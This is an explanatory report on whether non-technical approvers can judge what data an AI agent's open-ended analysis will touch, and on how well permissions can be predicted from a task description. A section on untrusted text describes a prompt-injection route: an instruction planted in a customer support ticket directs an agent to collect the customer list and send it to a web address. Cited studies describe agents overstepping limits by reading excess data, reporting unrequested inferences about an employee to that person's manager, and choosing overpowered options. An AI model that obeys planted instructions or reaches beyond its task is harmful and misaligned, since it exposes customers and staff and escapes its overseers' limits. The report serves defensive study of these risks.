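# Human approval of AI-agent data analysis: can business approvers judge the scope of a task?

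## The approval step and the people who give it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, such as database queries or email, over several steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to analyse their own data, and many require a person to approve the task before the agent begins. Often the approver is a manager, a budget holder or the official responsible for the data, and has no training in data engineering or programming. The approver reads a plain-language description of the task, perhaps one sentence long, and decides whether the work may go ahead. It is not obvious how much such a person can tell from the description about the data the agent will read and the harm it could do.

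Suppose someone in a sales department gives an AI agent this instruction after a poor quarter: "Find out why customer renewals fell in the north-east last quarter, and send the sales directors a summary." That instruction is the task description. Vendors now build products around requests like it. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) announced a data agent for staff who do not write queries. The announcement's sample questions include why sales slowed down and which issues threaten renewals in the largest accounts.

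The same department might also ask the agent to "send last month's renewal total to the finance director". This task is closed because it involves one figure and one recipient, and a data specialist could name the table that holds the figure before the agent starts. The question about the north-east calls for an open-ended analysis, in which later steps depend on what earlier steps find. The agent will look into a handful of large accounts if they explain the fall, but if customers of every kind left at the same rate, it will look elsewhere and may search support tickets or staff records that nobody mentioned.

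### How an agent gets at the data

Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model only generates text, so it cannot open a database itself. It writes a request, such as a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the software around it runs the query and returns the result. The model uses that result to write its next request, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds controls around the model. Access controls limit what the agent may see, use or change, guardrails check for unsafe instructions and behaviour, a log records the agent's actions, and a human has to give approval at some points.

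*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes the loop in a tool that OpenAI's employees use. When an intermediate result looks wrong, for example because a query returned no rows, the agent looks for the cause, changes its approach and tries again. Its builders found that highly prescriptive prompts made the results worse, so they shifted to stating the goal and letting the model choose the steps. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it is awkward for an approver because the steps determine which data the agent reads.

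The agent also needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves it is allowed to query the database. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own credentials, which lets the agent impersonate them and makes it harder to establish later who did what. NIST prefers that agents have their own identities and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. OpenAI's internal tool uses pass-through access, so it can query only the tables that the employee using it may already read. The same sentence about renewals therefore reaches different data depending on who submits it, and an approver who sees only the sentence cannot tell which data that is.

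### Where approval comes in the sequence

In outline, someone writes a task description and an approver confirms it. An administrator or an automated system then issues the permissions, the agent runs, and the system records what happened and who authorized it.

Real products order these steps differently. In Microsoft Entra, a system that firms use to manage accounts and access, an IT administrator first assembles an "access package", which Microsoft describes as a bundle of group memberships, directory roles and permissions to call particular applications. The administrator also sets who may request the package, how many stages of approval it needs (up to three) and when the access ends. A business representative can then request the package for an agent, or the agent can do so programmatically. Once the approvers accept, the agent has access until the end date. The representative is notified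 as that date approaches and may ask for an extension, which can trigger a new round of approval. If the representative does nothing, the access lapses.

The administrator can decide what an access package contains before anyone proposes a particular task. Microsoft recommends these packages for giving standard access to many agents with the same needs, such as customer-support agents. An approver who accepts a package for the renewals analysis accepts everything in it, though the administrator may have chosen the contents for reasons unrelated to that analysis.

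Approval can also come while the agent is running. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and products, counted 15 production systems that pause the agent to ask a person for a decision. These pauses, together with settings that configure the agent's scope, are the most widely deployed kind of control in industry. A sales manager might approve the renewals task in the morning and be asked about a particular database an hour later.

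The last step in the sequence is the record. In *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, Hong (2026) describes a system in which a single task identifier links the sender's authority to submit the work, the agent that received it, any approval it needed and the evidence of the result. Such links are not yet standard practice. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations can tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation.

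### What a yes covers

Four terms describe what passes between the approver and the agent. People use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech, which makes most of the problems hard to see.

| Term | Meaning | In the renewals task |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The data a task may read and combine, the people it concerns, the actions allowed, who receives the results, and for how long | The sentence names the recipients and leaves most of the rest open |
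| Permission | A technical right to perform one kind of operation | Reading a database; sending email |
| Grant | The set of permissions and conditions an agent holds for one task | For example, read access to the sales database until Friday, and email to the sales directors only |
| Approval | A person's explicit confirmation that a task, plan or action may go ahead | The regional sales head's yes |

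In their survey of the technical research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish permission, grant and approval in much the same way. They add that a grant delegates part of the user's own authority and stays within the organisation's policy.

A person can approve a task without knowing which permissions will be granted for it, because they approve only the written description and someone or something else works out the permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a trained classifier that reads the description and predicts which of 15 permissions, such as database_read and email_send_external, the task needs. A sales head could approve the renewals task without seeing those names, and seeing them might not help much, because "database read" looks the same whether the database holds renewal dates or salaries.

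Limits that the approver did understand can also be lost before they reach the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows one summary to go to one person, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and cannot stop the same summary from going to Bob, even though each component has applied its own rules correctly. In the renewals task, the same translation would turn "send the sales directors a summary" into a right to send anything to anyone. The closed task, which sends a single figure to the finance director, would have the same problem.

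An agent can also hold a permission for something that nobody asked it to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concluded that a permission system needs to distinguish what the user requested from what the agent is technically able to do. Hong's system records the two separately. Approval makes an action eligible to proceed, but the system still checks the current task, the scope and the agent's assignment before the action goes ahead.

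### Who the business approvers are

Microsoft's nearest equivalent to a business approver is the "sponsor". Microsoft expects sponsors to be business owners, product managers, team leads or others who understand what the agent is for. They are responsible for the agent's purpose, review its access and decide whether to keep it, but have no technical administrative access. Developers and IT staff, whom Microsoft calls owners, manage configuration and credentials. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, while owners are optional. A user who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor automatically becomes the sponsor. When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft passes the role to that person's manager.

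British government departments have had a similar role, the information asset owner, since a 2008 review of data handling. *Guidance on the information asset owner role*, updated in 2025, describes the owners as senior people, usually senior civil servants, with authority over the access, use, retention and disposal of a body of information. Some come from policy work and have no background in data. They may delegate the daily work but remain accountable for it, and their duties include ensuring that an AI service has passed an assessment before it gets access to the information.

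The head of sales for the north-east, if asked to approve the renewals task, would bring knowledge that a database administrator usually lacks. The sales head may know that a competitor cut its prices in the spring, or which customer would be furious to find its complaints in a circulated summary, and can estimate what losing that customer would cost. But the sales head probably does not know which tables hold the renewals or whose credentials the agent will use, and is unlikely to foresee what a join might reveal. A join combines rows from two tables through a shared field, such as a customer number, and the result can be sensitive even if neither table is sensitive on its own.

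OpenAI's data platform holds some 70,000 datasets, and Xu and colleagues quote an employee who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ and which to use. If people who work with the tables struggle to tell them apart, a manager reading a one-line request has little chance of doing so, however hard they try.

Access reviews, an older form of approval, offer some evidence on how managers cope. In these reviews, department heads and others check whether staff still need their access rights. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the names of roles and permissions often tell reviewers little, so reviewers guess, and tend to leave access in place. Ten identity-management experts questioned for the paper put the share of excessive rights in mid-sized and large organisations at 22.8% on average. In a real case the paper cites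 from earlier research, reviewers revoked 1.2% of rights. Because the two figures come from different places, the gap between them does not measure reviewers' error rate. Managers may also keep a doubtful right because removing it could interrupt someone's work, though such caution alone seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Access reviews also concern human staff, whose needs change more slowly than an agent's.

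### Why organisations ask them

Accountability is the most common reason for requiring approval. IMDA holds that organisations, and the people who oversee agents, remain answerable for what the agents do, and a named person's approval identifies who is answerable. In some settings the law also requires human oversight. Data ownership is another reason, and it is clearest in the British case, where the information asset owner has to answer for a leak, so it would be odd to give an agent access to the data without that person's agreement.

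An engineer can confirm that a query will run, but usually cannot judge whether the firm needs the answer or who should see it. Microsoft relies on sponsors' knowledge of an agent's purpose even in a security incident, when they may have to determine whether its behaviour is what the business expected. In a PwC Singapore case study in IMDA's framework, a "use case owner" confirms that using a report-drafting agent serves a legitimate business need. The owner remains accountable for that use, while a technology risk team advises on access rights and connected data sources.

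That division is hard to reconcile with other advice from IMDA, that the people who oversee agents should have the domain expertise to evaluate what the agents do. The renewals task requires expertise in both the customers and the database, and few people have both. If an organisation sends the request only to the sales head, it gets an informed judgement about whether the question is worth asking, but a much less informed one about what answering it will involve.

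### Three questions about one approval

Whether a business approver can judge a task like the renewals analysis depends on three questions, all of which need good answers.

The scope of a task may not be knowable when someone approves it. Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access that the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the authority an agent needs may change as the work turns up new subgoals. Booth and colleagues likewise ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. If nobody can know the scope in advance, better training or a clearer form will not enable approvers to judge it.

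An approver may not understand a task's scope even when all of it is listed. A data engineer might list every table and permission that the renewals task will need, and the sales head could read the whole list without being able to tell whether it is harmless or dangerous.

The approval may not limit what the agent then does. The sales head might receive an accurate description, understand it and approve exactly that, while the agent works with a credential that lets it write to anyone.

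## Why a task description does not fix what data an analysis will touch

The renewals request is for an explanation that nobody has yet, so the data the agent reads depends on facts that the sales head does not know when approving the task. A hypothetical run illustrates this, and an ordinary human analyst could have taken every step in it.

### Where the renewals task leads

Before the agent can read the contracts, which any sales head would expect it to use, it has to find them. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model combined data from two databases, and labelled each action by hand. The model usually looked at table structures and sample data first, then at statistics for particular columns, and then attempted the query. Sample data consists of real rows, so an agent that samples a table to check whether it is relevant has already read some of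 it. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes the same behaviour as a burst of small probing queries, each of which may touch new tables.

Next the agent has to decide what counts as a renewal, and it may not be able to tell from the contracts alone. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, tested data agents on a simulated food-delivery company with a warehouse of 235 tables. One task asked whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members. When a member's card was declined, the benefits stopped after seven more days, but the contract still looked live for about two weeks after that. Twenty-four runs took membership from the contract dates and got the wrong answer. The only three that got it right checked the billing history against orders that had received a member benefit. If an approver had allowed only the contracts table, the result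 would have looked neat but been wrong. The renewals agent will also need payment records, which the sales head would probably approve but might not think of.

Suppose the agent now finds that the renewal rate fell from 88% to 79%, and that most of the loss came from mid-sized customers who had renewed before. Prices and contract lengths do not explain the drop, so the agent turns to support tickets. The sales head could have foreseen this step, because unhappy customers complain to support.

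The customers who left had raised twice as many tickets as the others, but support staff had filed most of those tickets under "general query". The agent learns nothing from that label, so it opens the call transcripts. To predict this, the sales head would have to know that the company keeps transcripts and that its ticket categories are poor. Even then, nobody could list what the transcripts contain. A customer may have mentioned an illness to explain a late payment, or a member of staff may have complained about a colleague.

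Several customers complain in the transcripts that their account manager stopped returning calls. The agent matches customers to managers, finds that two people handled more than half of the lost accounts, and looks up their performance and absence records to see whether they were at work. This is the biggest shift in the run, from customers' data in the sales system to employees' data in the personnel system, where a long absence may hint at an illness. The task description mentions customer renewals but not account managers. A sales head who knew that someone had been away might have guessed that the agent would check absence records, but few people would expect it from the description alone.

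The managers of the remaining lost accounts were at work throughout, and those customers talked about a rival's offer. The agent therefore searches the web for the rival's prices and for news about the customers. A sales head who remembered the rival's price cut in the spring could have predicted these searches better than a database engineer, but would be less likely to foresee that they may send customers' names outside the company.

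The agent could easily have followed a different trail. If the support staff had filed those tickets under a faulty software update, the agent would have gone to the engineers' fault log and might never have opened a staff record. The sales head can foresee the first steps and guess at some of the later ones, but cannot predict the whole trail without already knowing most of the answer.

### Fixing the question does not fix the analysis

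One remedy would be to write a more specific description. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested a very specific one, giving each AI agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then leaving it to do the analysis alone. The three datasets concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

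Four language models ran the analyses under five sets of instructions. The most sceptical instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most confirmation-seeking ones encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those that invented results, reported the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty, which left 3,303.

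Analyses of the television-news data that had passed the audit still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions on that dataset, and by 66 points on the programming dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most confirmation-seeking instructions and 23% under neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

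Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. This is mildly reassuring for the renewals task, since "find out why" is fairly neutral. An instruction like "show that our prices drove them away" would be riskier.

Human analysts diverge in the same way. The referee data comes from a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, in which 29 teams analysed it independently. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to Bertran and colleagues, who attribute such disagreements to an accumulation of reasonable decisions rather than to error or lack of expertise. If they are right, using a more capable model will not eliminate such disagreements.

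*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) mapped these decisions from the analysts' code. It took 204 of the AI analyses of the referee data, all by one model, and 19 by human teams, and grouped the decisions that answered the same question. It classed 17 questions as pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses faced them and the analysts were genuinely split on the answer.

The choice of how to calculate standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is, best explained which verdict an AI analysis reached. A manager is unlikely to specify that choice in a task description. Around 7 to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so a manager could not have found them by reading the report either.

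All of these analysts received the whole dataset at the start. The studies therefore show that a task's wording leaves analytic choices open, but they do not measure which tables an agent opens. Those choices probably affect which tables it opens, because an agent that decides to account for staff turnover has to fetch staff data. Showing this would require experiments in which the agent must find its own data.

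### What agents open when they choose for themselves

Some of that evidence comes from research on text-to-SQL, the translation of ordinary questions into database queries. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) assembled 101 realistic questions and wrote out the queries that each could reasonably mean, 413 in all. One question, "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995," could mean 32 different queries. Revenue can be counted before or after discounts, and with or without returned goods, and any of four dates could be used to place a sale in 1995. "Each nation" can mean the customer's nation or the supplier's, and that choice determines whether the query reads the customer table or the supplier table.

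Hu and colleagues chose these questions because they were ambiguous, so the results do not show how common ambiguity is in ordinary requests. Many of the alternative readings change the arithmetic but not the tables used. The finding that matters more for approval is that the ambiguities are hard to notice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which could inspect the structure of the database, found every ambiguity and every reading in only 41% of tasks. It returned the intended result in 52% of tasks when it had to clarify the meaning with a simulated user, and in 75% when the researchers supplied the meaning. A sales head who sees only the sentence has less information than the model had.

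Careful wording cannot remove all the ambiguity from a task description, because some of it lies in the database. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses a test set whose makers had added duplicate columns, duplicate tables and precomputed totals to existing databases, so that one clear question had several correct queries. Real data warehouses accumulate such redundancy through years of migrations and acquisitions. Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately kept it out of their warehouse, and the consultants who advised them said this was the most significant difference from their customers' systems.

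Agents also need tables that no approver would think to mention. According to *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes a query system for financial data, the answer rarely sits in a single table, and some tables serve only to connect others. *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) gives an example in which software that scores each table separately keeps the two tables the question names and drops the one that connects them. In the renewals task, the table that assigns customers to account managers is one of these connecting tables. It looks like routine bookkeeping, but it lets the agent link a lost customer to an employee's absence record.

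Designers often handle this uncertainty by including tables that may not be needed. *EviLink* (2026) instructs the model to include any table it cannot rule out with certainty, and a later stage trims the list. The agent in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) picks an initial set of tables and fetches more when a query fails because something is missing. At this stage, both systems give the model descriptions of tables rather than their full contents, but neither has a fixed list of tables that an approver could see beforehand.

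*Sophrosyne* (Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan, 2026) measured how many tables agents inspect beyond those they need. Across 157 questions, three models inspected up to 65% more tables than the correct queries used, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The agents were inspecting table structure, so the figure does not mean that they read 65% more customer records. The extra inspection also led to mistakes, because the agents included irrelevant tables in their queries. When the researchers' software flagged tables that were probably irrelevant, all three models gave more correct answers, by up to about four percentage points.

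The amount of data read also depends on which model does the work. On the same 210 tasks, the models that Tomitsuka and colleagues tested scanned between 0.04 and 0.26 tebibytes per task on average (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Part of this spread reflects failure, since the model that scanned the least solved almost none of the tasks. The four best models were closer together, at 0.10 to 0.13. Volume is also a crude measure, because it counts repeated reading and ignores how sensitive the data is. Still, a company that changes its agent's model may change how much data the agent reads, even if the wording of the approval stays the same. For files, *Read Less, Solve More* (2026) reports that agents tend to open whole documents when they need only a small part, which can use up to 17.3 times as much text without improving the result.

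*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an approver would want to know. The researchers wrote 1,182 test cases and, before running any model, identified the minimum data each one required. An item counted as required only if the task would fail without it. In one case, the user asks for a scholarship report in a named document, but a spreadsheet with the same name also contains details of psychiatric treatment. In another, the agent needs two laboratory values and can request either those two fields or the patient's entire record, including the national identity number and home address.

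All ten models took more sensitive data than they needed, in 7% to 52% of cases. When five of the models were instructed to respect privacy, each did this less often, but the rate fell by less than half. Models that completed more tasks also tended to take excess data more often. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, with one of the highest completion rates but an excess rate of only 21%.

The results are not estimates of how often today's agents overstep in a real office, because the researchers built each case around a temptation to take too much and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A more important limit for open-ended work is that Zhang and colleagues could count excess data only because they knew the minimum in advance. They suggest that the owner of a real workflow should set that minimum with a data specialist. That would work for sending one renewal total to the finance director.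 But nobody can specify the minimum for the renewals analysis in advance, because the absence records were irrelevant until the agent read the transcripts. Even then, reading the absence records might be sound analysis and still be something the company would have refused to allow.

### Harm from combinations and results

Even if the sales head received a complete list of sources, perhaps from software that predicts permissions from the task description, the list would understate the risk because it shows each source separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can have permission for every item it reads and still arrive at knowledge that nobody authorised. Agents make this old problem worse because people use them to connect information from different places.

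In the renewals task, everyone in the office may know which manager looks after which customers. The renewal dates are routine, and the absence calendar may be no secret within the team. But suppose the agent combines them and writes in its summary that renewals halved among customers whose account manager was away in February. The sentence contains no name, but if only one manager was away that month, every sales director will know who it was and read the sentence as a judgment on that person's absence. The directors will have learned this without access to the absence records.

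*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) uses the term "mosaic effect", borrowed from intelligence work, for harmless pieces of information that become revealing when combined. In its example, an agent combines traces of an employee's activity, including a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid, and infers that the employee may be thinking of joining a competitor. It includes this inference in a report to the employee's manager, although the task did not require it. According to the paper, one plausible reason is that training rewards models for complete and helpful answers. If so, the thoroughness that helps an agent find out why renewals fell also makes it more likely to report information about people that the task does not require.

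Simple arithmetic can have the same effect. Suppose the personnel department releases pay only as team totals, so that nobody can see what an individual earns. The agent wants to compare the cost of the north-east team with that of other teams, and finds that its ten members have a total pay of 612,000. One of them was away for much of the quarter, so the agent repeats the calculation without that person to make the comparison fairer. The total for the other nine is 548,000. Anyone who sees both figures can subtract:

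612,000 − 548,000 = 64,000

The absent member earns 64,000. Neither total reveals anyone's pay by itself, and an approver who saw "team pay totals" on a list would have little reason to object. A rule that every total must cover at least five people would allow both. The two totals can also come from different tasks. If last month's budget report contained the first, the agent needs to produce only the second, and the person approving today's task may never have seen the report.

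Statisticians have long called this problem differencing. The main defenses are to reject any query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one person's figure, or to add a small random error to each total. If each total is off by up to 5,000, the difference between them is off by at most 10,000, so the directors would still learn roughly what their colleague earns.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that neither defence transfers directly to agents that work with several tools. In this case, a check inside the pay database cannot take account of a total that the agent found in a spreadsheet. The paper lists other possibilities, such as labels that follow data from one tool to the next and human approval for high-risk conclusions, but presents none as a settled answer. An approval request could also warn about combinations of data, but only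 those that someone has already thought of.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A different danger arises when an agent can read private data, reads text written by outsiders, and can send information out. Each of these is ordinary on its own, but together they let an outsider steal data through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from one a stranger has planted in a document.

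In the renewals run, the support tickets are untrusted text because customers write them. Anyone who can submit a ticket can include an instruction for AI agents, for example to collect the region's customer list and put it in a request to a particular web address. As long as the agent can read only contracts and tickets and cannot send anything out, the instruction may spoil the analysis but cannot leak data. Later the agent also has call transcripts and staff records. Once it starts searching the web, the attacker could get data out, because a request for a web page can carry data in the address.

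Data could also leave through the summary email. The agent can send it only to the listed sales directors if the system enforces that list, but to anybody if the agent's credential allows it.

The sales head could reasonably approve each of these steps separately. Support tickets are an obvious place to look for unhappy customers, and a search for a competitor's prices seems harmless. To see the danger, the sales head would have to consider what the agent can read together with what it can send. *AgentRaft* (2026) sorts agents' tools into those that retrieve information, such as email and web content, those that process it, and those that deliver results to third parties. The renewals agent needs all three kinds. A list of internal databases covers only some of the retrieval tools, and omits the web pages that may contain planted text and the channels through which data could leave.

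Data can also leak without an attacker. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) found that an observer can infer personal attributes of a user from an agent's legitimate requests to its tools, including attributes that the task did not make explicit. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, because a search has to contain search terms, but agents often include more than they need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-4o, on 20 realistic tasks and found that between 81 and 88% of their tool calls contained at least one sensitive item that the call did not require. When instructed to protect privacy, the best of the three still included such items in more than a third of its calls.

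Twenty tasks is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, so current agents may well do better. But a single careless search by the renewals agent could expose a customer's private information. If it searched for the customer's name together with "unpaid invoices", the search company would learn something the customer had told only its supplier.

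## How well permissions can be predicted from a task description

The sales head cannot foresee every table the renewals agent will open, but a rougher forecast would still be useful. Before the agent starts, someone might at least work out whether it needs to read databases, search the web or send email outside the company. Several research groups have built software to predict this from the task description.

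These results bear on human approvers too. If software with a full list of the available permissions often picks the wrong ones, a manager who reads the same request should find the choice at least as hard. This argument is weaker if the manager knows relevant things about the company that the request leaves out.

### Six hundred invented tasks

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan built a set of tasks to test how well permissions can be predicted from a task description. Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that staff at a fictional software company with six departments might send to an agent, based on the company's policy. Some requests mention an approaching deadline or an unexpected question from an executive, and a few contain typos.

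In a separate step, a language model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions, from the paper's list of 15, that would let an agent complete it. Most tasks need two to four. The model that wrote the requests did not have this list. If it had, it might have worded the requests to suit the labels, which would have made prediction artificially easy.

To check the labels, an expert reviewer labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers. Noyan measured agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters because any labeller would refuse most of the 15 permissions for most tasks, so the labels would often match by chance. Kappa was 0.917, which is very high.

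Even so, the reviewer and the model differed on at least one permission in 20 of the 60 tasks. The reviewer re-examined these disagreements and attributed ten to human error and eight to the model, leaving two as ambiguous. With the corrected labels, kappa rose to 0.967. This figure is less independent than the original because the same person made the human labels and settled the disagreements. The reviewer, an expert who knew all 15 permissions, still made errors in about one task in six.

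### Counting mistakes in both directions

Software that predicts permissions can over-grant, by giving a task a permission it does not need, or under-grant, by withholding one it needs. Noyan's over-grant rate is the share of tasks that receive at least one unnecessary permission, and the under-grant rate is the share that lack at least one necessary permission.

| Task | Permissions needed | Permissions granted | Result |
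|---|---|---|---|
| Post last month's renewal total in the finance channel | Database read, Slack write | Database read, Slack write | Correct |
| Summarise a page of the internal wiki | Wiki read | Wiki read, database read | Over-grant |
| Email a renewal offer to a customer | Customer-record read, external email | Customer-record read | Under-grant |
| Compare open support issues with contract terms | Issue-tracker read, database read | Issue-tracker read, wiki read | Both |

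Two of the four tasks have an over-grant and two have an under-grant, so both rates are 50%. The last task has both, so the software got only one task entirely right.

Noyan also weights each unnecessary permission by risk, from 1 for the least dangerous to 3 for the most. Database read has a weight of 3. If wiki read has a weight of 1, the weighted excess in the table is 3 + 1 = 4, or an average of 1 per task. Database read would then account for three quarters of the weighted excess but only half of the unnecessary permissions.

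A missing permission is also easier to notice than an unnecessary one. An agent stops or asks when it lacks a permission it needs, but an extra permission doesn't interrupt its work, so nobody has a reason to check.

### How the software did

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a small language classifier, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, on the same 100 tasks, giving it the list of permissions and six worked examples.

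The small classifier over-granted permissions on 23% of tasks and under-granted them on 21%. Haiku over-granted on 42% and under-granted on 11%.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard that a system would have to meet before a company could let it enforce permissions. It had to under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the different permissions. Noyan tested each model at six settings, which varied how confident it had to be before granting a permission. None met the standard, and changing the setting mostly traded unneeded permissions for under-grants or the reverse. At its strictest setting, the small classifier reached a precision of 0.94 but under-granted on 27% of tasks. Haiku's loosest setting lowered under-grants to 10% of tasks, but its precision was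 0.70.

Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025 and was never Anthropic's strongest model, so a current one might do better. But the small classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, an advantage it would lose in a new company. Noyan could not tell whether it had learned to interpret requests or had memorised what each department usually needs.

Imperfect prediction may still improve on what companies do now. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Compared with giving every task all 15 permissions, Noyan's classifier cut the risk-weighted total by 84%. Much of that reduction is easy to achieve because most tasks need only a few permissions, and the figure also counts necessary permissions that the classifier wrongly removed. The reduction is still a good reason to use such software as a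 filter, but an approver who trusted its output would accept an unnecessary permission in nearly one task in four.

### What "database read" leaves out

At the setting that Noyan recommends, the database read permission made up 25% of the small classifier's over-grants and 34% of its risk-weighted excess. The test had only 100 tasks, and the 25% represents about six of 24 over-grants, so the exact shares are unreliable. Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to the permission labels, because one label often covers actions with very different risks, and a better classifier still could not separate them.

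The concentration of errors does not prove this, since a permission that many tasks plausibly need will be involved in many errors anyway. Even a correct prediction does not specify which data the agent may read, because the same label covers renewal dates and salaries. High agreement on permissions therefore shows agreement about the kind of access, but the sales head mostly worries about which data the agent can read.

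"Database read" specifies only a type of action. The scope in *Bounded Agents* (2026) also limits the resources and classes of data, and rules out certain combinations of actions. According to the paper, coarser action categories make enforcement looser.

The label also leaves out the purpose. OAuth, the standard that many websites use to give an application limited access to someone's account, has the same gap. *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that an OAuth permission states what an application may do but not the task it serves. The task matters because the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another (*SkillScope*, 2026). In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent that summarises the open issues of one software project needs two read-only tools for that project. The user's next request,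 to fix a failing build, requires permission to change the code, and the one after that may concern a different project.

Noyan proposes splitting database read into separate permissions for less and more sensitive data. The original dataset rated each task's sensitivity as low, medium or high, but the expert reviewer and the model agreed on only 60% of the ratings, and most of the disagreement involved the medium rating. Noyan considered the ratings too unreliable and left them out of the evaluation. Splitting the permission would therefore depend on the judgement that the reviewer and the model found hardest to agree on. A clearer test might help, such as whether the data contains personal information, and Noyan suggests relabelling the tasks on that basis. For the renewals task, however, someone would have to apply the test before the agent has decided which records to open.

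### Longer tasks and vaguer requests

Prediction gets harder as a task needs more kinds of access. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, tested a system that checks an agent's requests against the user's original words. Each time the agent asks to use a tool, a language model judges whether the tool suits the task, based on the task and a description of the tool. The Cisco researchers generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools, then mixed the correct tool requests with incorrect ones, mostly for tools from the same family.

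The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged 96% of requests correctly when a task needed one tool, 86% when it needed two and 72% when it needed three. Accuracy fell mostly because GPT-4o refused more of the tools that the task needed. It accepted 99% of them in one-tool tasks but only 57% in three-tool tasks.

An agent usually needs all of its tools, so the more tools a task requires, the more likely one of these refusals is to block it. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, a three-tool task would get everything it needed about 19% of the time (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57). El Helou and colleagues report an under-grant rate of 78% when they combine the decisions for each task, which leaves 22%, close to that estimate. The renewals run described earlier needed seven kinds of access, from contracts to email. Under the same assumption, software that recognised each of them 95% of the time would get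 the whole set right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

How the tasks were worded made a large difference. El Helou and colleagues had told the model that wrote their tasks to avoid asking for tools directly. They repeated the test on a public collection in which most tasks spell out the actions, often as a list. On those tasks, GPT-4o accepted 86% of the necessary tools even when a task needed three. A request such as "Find out why customer renewals fell" names no action that would suggest the agent needs support tickets, let alone personnel files.

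The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 command-line tasks and asked which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. The models could see the computer's environment as well as the instruction, so they had more information than Noyan's classifier. According to Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, frontier models still withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that the tasks did not need.

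Tu and Tu also summarise *FORTIS* (2026), which tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, would choose the least powerful option that was enough for a task. The models often chose a more powerful one, and did so more often when the request was incomplete or the task was loosely defined. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents with underspecified instructions rarely gave up and instead guessed, and 56% to 68% of their runs crossed at least one boundary. Both studies suggest that vague business requests are harder than the average test task.

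Training can reduce the errors, at least on tasks similar to those used in training. Tu and Tu trained a small model to use no more authority than each task required. The share of held-out tasks that it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%, but on problems from *FORTIS*, the rate of excessive choices fell only from 43% to 41%. The authority needed for each of their own tasks was defined in advance, and most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to tasks of that type.

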